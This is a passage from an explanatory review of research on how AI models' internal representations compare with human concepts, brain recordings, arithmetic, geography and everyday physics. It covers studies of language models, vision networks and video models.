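| Actions of hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Actions of foot and leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, and both gained most over their text-only predecessors on scales related to sight. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with human ratings of visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. But images cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini also learned from them and still fell far short of people on sight and touch. GPT-4 may also have differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that its developer has not published.

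Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because people seldom write about the movements involved in using a thing, or because such knowledge depends on having a body. More detailed text could close the gap under the first explanation but not the second. GPT-4's scores show that a model without a body can match people on some of these scales. However, the task was to give the ratings that people would give. A model can do that using what people have written about lifting and kicking, without any concept of the forces involved.

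More recent models still differ from people when nobody tells them which property to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, and compared how much the lists drew on the senses, feelings and social life. The gap between the models and people was large and consistent. But earlier studies cited in the paper found that language models can approximate people's ratings of feelings and sensory experience, and Gemma models contained internal features related to such properties. So at least some of this information seems to have been available to the models, but it had less influence on what they wrote when not asked about it directly.

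### Predicting brain recordings

The second kind of comparison tests whether a network's activity can predict a brain's activity. Researchers show people and a network the same images, then fit a formula that converts one's activity into the other's. They usually measure brain activity in one of two ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow at thousands of small locations in the brain, called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields around the head, with less spatial detail but much better timing.

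Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, write this fit as

$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds the network's activity for one image, and the same row of $Y$ holds the brain's activity for that image. $W$ contains the weights used to predict brain activity from network activity, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on large weights. The researchers fit $W$ on some of the images, then use it to predict the brain's responses to the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

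Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels or captions, varying one factor at a time. Training had the largest effect they measured. The average score across voxels was 0.03 for a network with random weights and 0.09 after full training, with 0.45 in the best voxel. Size mattered much less. In a separate comparison, a network with about 50 times as many adjustable numbers scored 0.107, compared with 0.096 for the smaller one.

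To test how training images affect a network's similarity to the brain, researchers trained three networks of identical design on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. The network trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, as expected if the similarity comes from the training data. But the test favoured this network, because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday scenes. A fairer experiment would also record people's brain activity while they looked at satellite images and microscope images of cells.

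The network also matched the brain in its order of processing. Its early layers best predicted the brain's early responses and its late layers best predicted the later ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between layer and timing. During training, the network came to match the visual areas at the back of the brain long before it matched areas at the front. These matches in order are more specific than an overall score and less likely to arise by chance. They could still reflect a shared way of learning, since both systems may have to detect edges before they can recognise objects, whatever the objects are.

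### How a flexible fit can overstate the match

A fitted formula can make two very different representations look alike. Suppose a network describes each object by a hundred numbers, of which 99 record its colour and one, much smaller than the rest, records its weight. If a brain area responds only to weight, the formula can multiply that number and leave out the others. Its predictions would be nearly perfect, even though the network represents a red feather and a red brick as similar and the brain area does not. Testing on new images doesn't remove this problem, because the formula would use the same number for those images too.

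Du and colleagues' results show how much the method of comparison can matter. They compared brain recordings with the human and model maps from the odd-one-out task. When they compared similarities between objects directly, ChatGPT-3.5's map matched the recordings about 60 per cent as well as the human map did. Fitting weights for each voxel raised this to about 90 per cent, which hid most of the difference between the model and the people.

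Vector width is another source of error, because a wider network gives the fit more numbers to choose from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used fitted predictions. Several found that larger language models predict brain activity better. But Lin and colleagues, whose study controlled for width most directly, compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. The review still concludes that the evidence supports convergence with scale, which seems too generous given that result.

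Less flexible methods also find some agreement. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, tried to identify from brain activity which of 1,291 words in a Harry Potter story a person was reading. For the best models, the right word was among the ten closest candidates up to about 25 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent by chance and about 6 per cent for fastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. Larger models did better even when the researchers only rotated one representation onto the other or compared similarities directly, so the match is not just a product of flexible fitting. But the baselines did not include untrained networks of the same width, so the results cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of size.

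The amount of text also matters less than the convergence hypothesis suggests. In another study in López-Cardona and colleagues' review, language models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Training on more text improved the models' text prediction without making them more like the brain. The models therefore seem to acquire most of their similarity to the brain early in training.

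### Convex concepts

Some researchers look for a general property of human concepts in networks instead of comparing individual judgements. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept occupies a convex region of a mental space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, if two shades both count as red, so should every shade between them. Two of his reasons, according to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), are evidence from how people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions.

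Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether networks have this property. They took two images that a network classifies as, say, cats, and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their vectors at one layer. They then intervened by feeding each point through the remaining layers, and counted how many the network classified as cats. For a second measure, they linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the shortest chain of links between two cats passed only through other cats.

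In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, researchers reported finding approximately convex regions in neural networks for images, sound, text, medical images and human movement. Further training on a specific task made the regions more convex, and classes whose regions were more convex beforehand were easier to learn. Jensen (2025) presented the work in a university news article as a link between human and machine learning.

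Part of this convexity follows from how the networks are built. The last step of a typical classifier gives each class a score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $z$ is the vector and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are fixed numbers for class $c$, and picks the class with the highest score. The difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so if "cat" scores higher than "dog" at both ends, it scores higher everywhere in between. The regions in the last layer are therefore convex whatever the network has learned, as Tětková and colleagues point out. Convexity in earlier layers is more informative about what the network has learned, although they note that other common components of networks also favour it.

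The classes also came from people. The image test used 1,000 human categories. Where a network had not learned to classify, the researchers defined the regions by training a final layer on human labels. The movement data were physical measurements from accelerometers that 152 people wore on their wrists, but the classes were human activities, not values of acceleration or force.

Convexity would be a weak test of how well a model represents a physical quantity. On a scale of weight, a convex region is an interval, such as everything between 1 and 5 kilograms. Convexity, like neighbour overlap, can therefore be perfect even when the distances between weights are wrong.

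### Whether a match with people is a match with reality

Du and colleagues argue that the similarity between models and people, despite their different inputs, points to something beyond patterns in the data. But the inputs were not independent, because the 1,854 objects came from a collection of items chosen for their practical use in daily life, and the definitions given to ChatGPT-3.5 came from human-written dictionaries and encyclopedias.

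Some of the shared dimensions also depend on human needs. Food is one of the clearest dimensions in all three maps, and things count as food because people can eat them. Milk is much closer to water than to bread in density or chemical composition, so a model that groups milk with bread has learned something true about people and their diet, most likely from its training data.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image models represented food and animals well, but not objects related to royalty or sport. This difference could reflect which categories are real, since animals resemble each other in many ways, while a crown and a throne belong together only by human convention. It could equally reflect the use of photographs, which show what animals have in common much more clearly than what a crown has to do with a throne.

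Few of these studies tested physical concepts directly. Du and colleagues found dimensions that they interpret as hardness, temperature, flatness and elongation, but these labels are human descriptions of the objects that score highest on each dimension, not measured quantities. Size is the only physical quantity among Xu and colleagues' rating scales, which do not cover weight or speed. People rated the size of ideas as well as objects, so these ratings are not measurements of physical size.

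The brain studies involve even less physics. Raugel and colleagues' network predicted activity in MT, an area best known for responding to motion, but their participants were looking at still photographs. The match therefore reflects MT's responses to other features of a picture. Most of the evidence in both the behavioural and the brain studies is about which kinds of object are grouped together.

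Human judgement is also the wrong standard for physical quantities. Many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one of the same size. A model that predicted the fall of both balls correctly would match human judgement less well than a model that made the same mistake.

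## How language models represent numbers, places and dates

People can get sums wrong, but arithmetic has its own standard of correctness, so researchers can compare a model's representation of numbers directly with arithmetic instead of with human judgements. In most of the models they have examined, the representations of numbers lie on circles.

### Adding by rotation

On a dial with ten marks, each step forward turns the pointer by 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees, and so are 17 and 27, because the dial shows only the last digit. A dial with two marks shows whether a number is odd or even. A dial with a hundred marks shows the last two digits, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. Several dials together identify a number, as the hands of a clock identify a time. The number of steps in a full turn is the dial's period. A network can store the pointer's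 position as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle.

On a dial, addition is rotation. To add 5 to 7 with a period of 10, start at 252 degrees and turn by another 180. The total of 432 degrees is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the mark for 2, the last digit of 12. A network can do this by multiplying and adding, because

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

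where $\omega = 2\pi/T$ for a dial of period $T$. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, a formula that appears in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). The score is 1 if $c$ falls on the same mark as the sum. For 7 + 5, two dials are enough to pick out 12 from these candidates:

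| Candidate answer | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 7 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, here 113. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the calculation from the network's weights and activity, then removed periodic components to confirm that the answers depended on them.

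The network saw no human text, so it can't have learned the circles from human language. Circles suit the task because modular addition wraps around. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also used periodic features when it learned modular addition from pictures that represented numbers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that simpler networks use many more periods than transformers do, and that different training settings can lead to a different mechanism.

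Modular multiplication long looked like an exception, because networks that had learned it seemed to use every period at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of analysis. If the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. With modulus 7 and base 3, for example, $3^2 = 9$ leaves a remainder of 2, and $3^3 = 27$ leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives $3^5 = 243$, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, a few clear periods appear, and they can see that the network multiplies by rotation.

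People use the same idea in logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614 to replace multiplication with addition. The match with the human concept is unusually close, even though the network learned only from products and remainders. But the exponents follow from the rules of modular multiplication, so the task forced this agreement. The example also shows that researchers can miss a structure if they don't already know to look for it.

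### Language models that add

Large language models represent numbers with features similar to those in networks trained on modular addition, although they never had to learn that task. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports periodic patterns in the number vectors of several models. When one model answered multiplication questions, the strongest periods were about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, all of which fit into ten a whole number of times.

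*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) adds a straight line to the circles. It describes the vector for a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ gives each entry a direction in the model's vector space. The first entry grows steadily with the number, so with a single circle the numbers would wind upwards like the steps of a spiral staircase. The data suggested the period of 100, but the researchers also chose it because people count in base ten, which means the formula partly assumes the pattern it describes.

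A model might have these features without using them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from 2024, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 into February, rather than rotating the circle on which it represents the names of the months halfway.

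Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one question into another. When they copied it from a question about months into an unrelated sum, the model gave the expected total, such as 14, in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. Copying from a sum such as 6 + 8 into questions about months, weekdays or hours gave the expected answer at least 40 per cent of the time. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the adding for all these tasks, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than the 12 of months or the 7 of weekdays.

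This is the strongest kind of evidence for a shared concept, and the model reuses an ordinary sum of the kind people learn at school. The model also had a circle of months but didn't use it to count months, so a neat shape in a representation may play no part in a calculation. However, the study covers only one model and small sums. The researchers could redirect the model's answers by changing the periodic features directly, but only after amplifying them tenfold, so other features probably contribute.

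### Peaks without remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compared many more systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs such as Mamba, and fixed word vectors that record which words tend to occur near each other. They took each system's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a list of values rises and falls with each period. Every system had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others.

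Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division. They trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, probes scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that processes text in sequence. They scored 29 on word2vec's fixed vectors and no better than chance on an LSTM, an older sequential design, even though the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

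They also prove that a strong periodic signal does not guarantee a readable remainder. Suppose a model gives each number $n$ a position on a line,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

where $n \bmod T$ is the remainder and $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ counts how many whole times $T$ goes into $n$. The strength of the signal at period $T$ depends on how far apart the average positions of the remainder groups are. Only $A$ affects this, because $B$ shifts all the averages by the same amount. But $B$ determines whether the groups overlap.

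Let $T$ be 10 and $A$ be 1. If $B$ is 0.001, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, and a probe can easily separate the digits. If $B$ is 20, the first ten numbers lie between 0 and 9 and the next ten between 20 and 29, so the last digits repeat in order along the whole line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches and give each stretch one label. Since every run of ten numbers contains each digit once, the probe's accuracy for a thousand numbers cannot exceed 10.9 per cent, and guessing gives 10 per cent. The signal at period 10 is equally strong in both cases. It is still necessary, because without it the average is the same for every last digit and a linear probe can do no better than chance.

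Variation within each group similarly hid the periodic signal in the LSTM. When Fu and colleagues added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, the last-digit score rose to 39. So networks trained on the same text can show the same peaks but differ in what can be read from them.

### Two routes to a readable remainder

The first way a model can learn a readable remainder is from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which parts matter. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the last-digit score did not.

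| Change to the training | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Model sees at most eight numbers at once | 77 |
| Model sees 64 tokens at once | 72 |
| Model sees only one number at once | 45 |
| Model sees two tokens at once | 41 |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 29 |
| Random numbers replace the originals, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The model learns from the words around a number, from other numbers nearby and from longer stretches of context, and none of these alone accounts for the full score. It learns least when the numbers no longer fit the surrounding text.

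The second route is training on addition alone, which works only if the numbers are long enough to take up several tokens. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits a nine-digit number into three blocks of three digits. The model then has to add each pair of blocks, include any carry and keep the remainder on division by 1,000. This forces it to learn modular addition, and the probes became nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the results varied with the training method and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance.

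Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, had earlier compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The similarities between numbers were more consistent across models than the similarities between randomly chosen pieces of words. The models also had exactly the same 63 strongest frequencies, but this is less striking because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number for which agreement was perfect. Since Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in a raw count of numbers, shared frequencies are weak evidence that the models have learned the same thing.

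Other results in the comparison are more convincing. A probe built from sine waves recovered the exact value of numbers in ordinary sentences with over 90 per cent accuracy in most of the layers tested. When models were about to make a mistake, the researchers pushed their activity towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. These figures are best cases, because the researchers tuned the strength of the push for each layer and operation, but they suggest the pattern affects the models' answers.

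### Why two, five and ten

The periods 2, 5 and 10 reflect decimal notation. A number's last decimal digit determines its remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, but not by 3 or 7. Nothing about quantity itself makes ten special, so there is no reason to expect these periods in a model that learned numbers from the world alone.

Fu and colleagues tested this by training networks on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. The base-10 network had readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 network had them for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 network had none, and its peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. Their explanation is that a remainder on division by 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, on division by 2 and by 5, so the network can split one problem into two easier ones. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 has no such split. This accounts for the difference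 between bases 10 and 15, but it doesn't fully explain why the base-16 network failed to learn even whether a number is odd, which the last digit also shows in base 16.

The result depends on the tokenizer as well as the base. In another experiment, the networks learned the same six-digit sums in ordinary decimal notation. The expected periods and remainders appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into blocks of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

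The models' agreement on 2, 5 and 10 therefore comes from the data, and the experiment with base 15 shows this unusually clearly. If people had counted in fifteens, the models would probably have agreed just as closely on other periods. The use of circles more likely comes from arithmetic, because the small networks used them for a modulus unrelated to decimal notation. Comparing models trained in different languages may not help much to separate the two influences. Štefánik and colleagues note that their models learned mainly from English, and that Chinese and Japanese often group digits in ten thousands instead of thousands, but both groupings use powers of ten.

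Larger models may learn properties of numbers that are not obvious from the notation. In DeepSeek-V3, the largest model Fu and colleagues tested, probes scored 84 for the remainder on division by 7 and 92 for division by 9, while probes on most of the smaller models scored near chance. The last digit alone does not determine these remainders. This could mean that DeepSeek-V3 represents number more generally, but the evidence comes from one model, and its longer vectors also give a probe more dimensions to use.

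### Exact and approximate number

People also have a sense of quantity that doesn't depend on notation. Adults, infants and many animals can tell which of two groups has more dots without counting. Accuracy depends on the ratio between the groups, so 10 dots are easy to tell from 20, while 100 are hard to tell from 110. Psychologists often describe this sense as a line on which equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200.

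The circles in language models resemble the written numerals that children learn at school more than the sense of quantity they already have. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 10, 20, 100 and 200 all fall at the same point, while 19 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2. The straight line in the spiral formula is closer to a sense of size, but its steps are equal, so the distance from 100 to 200 is ten times that from 10 to 20. A probe for remainders could not detect an approximate sense of number even if a model had one. A better test would be to check whether the model confuses 100 and 110 more often than 10 and 20.

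### Maps and timelines

Places and dates raise the same question about where a representation comes from, but here the representation can be checked against real locations and dates. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that the language models of the time had only limited knowledge of geography. The larger models did best, and the researchers suggested that their knowledge came from which words occur together.

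In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and each figure's year of death, from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 84 per cent of the variation in years. They concluded that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

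They also pointed out that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country each place belongs to, the probe could learn where each country is from its own training labels and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. Its predictions for the missing country became much worse but remained better than chance, and were often in roughly the right direction from other places. They called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

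Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word co-occurrence could produce such maps. They assume that how often two words occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

The ratio of $P_{ij}$ to $P_i\,P_j$ appears in the formula for pointwise mutual information, and $C$ is a function of the distance $d_{ij}$. For months, the assumption means that January and March appear together about as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each word is. Text from Wikipedia fits the assumption well.

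Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such a table vary as sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The vectors for American states vary in slow waves across the map, so a linear probe can estimate a state's latitude and longitude from its vector. The same shapes appear in large language models.

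The months still formed a circle after the researchers removed all the information about months occurring together. Seasonal words preserved the circle, because "ski" is more common near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of these words was enough to put the months in order, but number words were not.

Explanations based on word co-occurrence and on the world are largely compatible. Seasons exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and they affect which words people use together. The pattern also depends on who is writing. People in Australia go to the beach in December, so a model trained only on Australian text would link the same words differently.

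In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result could be reproduced without a language model. The study ran the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors, which do not vary with context. One version averaged the vectors of the words in a place's name. Another used a single vector for the place's Wikipedia article, so different places with the same name had different vectors. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries.

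| What the probe reads | Variation explained (latitude, longitude) | Typical error | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 48%, 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 79%, 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89%, 90% | 758 km | 0.36 |

Fixed vectors recover much of the map, though Llama-2-7B is far more precise. But guessing the average position of each place's country would account for about 96 per cent of the variation, so a high score mostly shows that a model puts places in the right country. The "timeline" is also coarse. The Wikipedia vectors predicted year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B, and none of the representations could order people well within a century, so they mainly sort people into centuries.

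Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2-7B's activity that the country alone could predict, and some finer geography remained. A new probe could no longer recover the coordinates, but its predictions still correlated with latitude within countries at 0.55. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average position. That test is very demanding, because the Americas and Oceania lie at opposite ends of the range of longitudes, and a linear probe has to extrapolate to reach them.

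Even a perfect probe would give locations in a human coordinate system. The Earth's rotation fixes the poles and the equator, but longitude is measured from Greenwich by convention, and the probe learns that convention from its labels. A table of coordinates is also very different from space as Kant understood it, as a form of human perception. A better test of whether a model represents location would separate where a place is from what its name suggests, as Barenholtz recommends. For example, a model that relies on the usual associations of "London" will put London, Ontario, in England, while one that represents location should put it in Canada, about two hours' drive from Toronto.

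## What video models learn about everyday physics

A language model learns about objects from what people write about them, while a video model can learn from footage alone, without words or labels. People still choose what to film, but they don't choose the physical laws that make a dropped cup fall.

Long before they can say so, infants expect an object to keep existing when it is out of sight (permanence), to move along an unbroken path (continuity), and not to pass through other objects (solidity). Some psychologists attribute these expectations to "core knowledge", a set of innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, space and number.

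### The surprise test

Because infants can't answer questions, psychologists show them two scenes that differ in one respect. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Looking time is indirect evidence because an infant may prefer the look of one scene. Psychologists usually show similar scenes beforehand to reduce this effect.

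Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA is trained to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels, so it can ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

In the test, V-JEPA receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. "Surprise" is the name for its prediction error,

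$$S_t = \|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|_1$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted representation, $z_t$ is the representation of what actually follows, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between their entries. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts (0.9, 0.2), and the first entry is high when a ball is visible. If the ball reappears and the actual vector is (0.8, 0.2), the surprise is 0.1. If the ball has vanished and the vector is (0.1, 0.2), the surprise is 0.8. The researchers averaged the surprise over each clip and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average.

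V-JEPA was correct for 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. These are best-case figures because, for each property, the researchers chose the video length that gave the highest score. With one fixed length, the scores fell but stayed above chance.

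VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, scored barely above untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that answer in text and are now several generations old. But the comparison was uneven, because VideoMAEv2 had learned from different videos than V-JEPA, and the text-based models don't predict video. The researchers instead asked those models which clip broke the laws of physics. Gemini gave no choice in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which they counted as errors. V-JEPA did better than these models, but that doesn't show that predicting pixels or text can never work.

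### What V-JEPA learned and what it missed

Garrido and colleagues also compared five smaller V-JEPA networks, trained only on tutorial videos, with 20 untrained ones. The table gives the average percentage of correct pairs for some of the properties on which training helped.

| Property | Test set | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | IntPhys | 86 | 51 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 84 | 52 |
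| Support (unsupported things fall) | GRASP | 98 | 58 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75 | 55 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65 | 55 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62 | 54 |

On GRASP, training made no reliable difference for solidity, collisions or constant colour. It also made no reliable difference for gravity and solidity on InfLevel-lab. Those tests required the model to remember an earlier scene, such as one showing whether a cup had a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Memory is a less likely explanation for the failures on GRASP. The researchers suggest that the frame rate was too low, that objects seldom interact in the training videos, or that a learner has to handle objects itself. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also questions whether watching is enough.

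The largest V-JEPA outperformed people on IntPhys. It was wrong on 0.3 per cent of the pairs that tested permanence, compared with 12.5 per cent for people. But the two clips in a pair match pixel for pixel apart from the impossible event, so even a tiny difference in prediction error is enough to identify the impossible clip. When judging clips one at a time, the two had much closer error rates, at 19 and 24 per cent. Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

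A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique footage, repeated many times, scored over 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need built-in core knowledge to acquire these expectations. That seems right for permanence and continuity, but the model never acquired solidity, and the result doesn't settle whether infants are born with these expectations.

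### Speed and direction inside the models

Prediction error shows that a clip is unexpected, but not which quantities the model used. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for those quantities in VideoMAEv2 and in V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA. They trained probes on each layer to tell possible clips from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy jumped from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAEv2 had a similar jump, even though VideoMAEv2 had done poorly on the surprise test, so its representations apparently contained relevant information that its pixel errors did not reveal.

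Joseph and colleagues used simulated clips of a rolling ball and found that probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from the same point one-third of the way through the network. Physicists define acceleration as the rate at which velocity changes, and velocity combines speed with direction. The networks seem to compute acceleration without first computing velocity. Individual neurons respond most strongly to particular directions and together cover the full circle, much like the circles that language models use for numbers.

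The researchers then suppressed attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, between nearby parts of the video in layers about a third of the way through the network. The probe's explained variation in direction fell from 97 to 14 per cent, and accuracy on impossible clips fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Accuracy at classifying photographs hardly changed. Representing direction and recognising impossible clips therefore depend on the same local processing of motion.

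In a second intervention, the researchers tried to change the direction itself. Shifting the activity along a single probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from its target, while shifting it along dozens of axes at once brought the decoded direction within half a degree. But they measured success by reading the direction back with probes and did not test whether the model then predicted that the ball would roll somewhere else, so it remains unclear whether the model uses this direction.

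Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models lack the compact, reusable variables of a physics simulator. They base this partly on the finding that the probes for direction and for impossibility rely on nearly perpendicular parts of the representation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a ball vanishing is impossible whether it was rolling left or right. Even a model that tracked direction in order to detect impossible events could therefore represent direction and impossibility separately.

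### Realistic videos with the wrong physics

Video generators, which produce new footage from a picture or a description, face a harder test because they have to show what happens next. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. A generator receives the scene up to the moment when the first domino tips and has to produce the next five seconds. In a correct video, the dominoes beyond the duck stay standing.

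The score combines four comparisons between the generated video and the real recording. One divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If each shows movement in 100 pixels and 50 of these coincide, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The other three compare when movement happens, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match. Because even real events vary a little, the researchers filmed every experiment twice and set the second recording's score at 100 per cent. The best generator of the time scored 29.5 per cent. The visual realism of a generator's videos was unrelated to how well they followed physics.

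Some of the errors came from the benchmark. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test clips and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description said a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck but not how fast, which nobody could tell from a single frame. After correcting these faults and changing the scoring, they tested six newer generators. Four of the 15 pairs changed order, and Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore poor evidence that one generator has learned more physics than another.

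### From matching colours to swinging lamps

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), an early study by Kang, Yue and colleagues, suggests what those patterns might be. It found that generators trained on simple simulations handled unfamiliar cases by imitating the most similar training clip. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape.

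This order matters because a physicist would put velocity before colour. Suppose that in every training clip the red balls move fast and the blue balls move slowly. "A ball keeps the speed it starts with" and "red balls are fast" both fit all the clips. A generator that puts colour before velocity will slow down a blue ball that starts out fast. It would still predict clips like those in training as well as a physicist would, even though it relied on colour, which has no effect on the motion.

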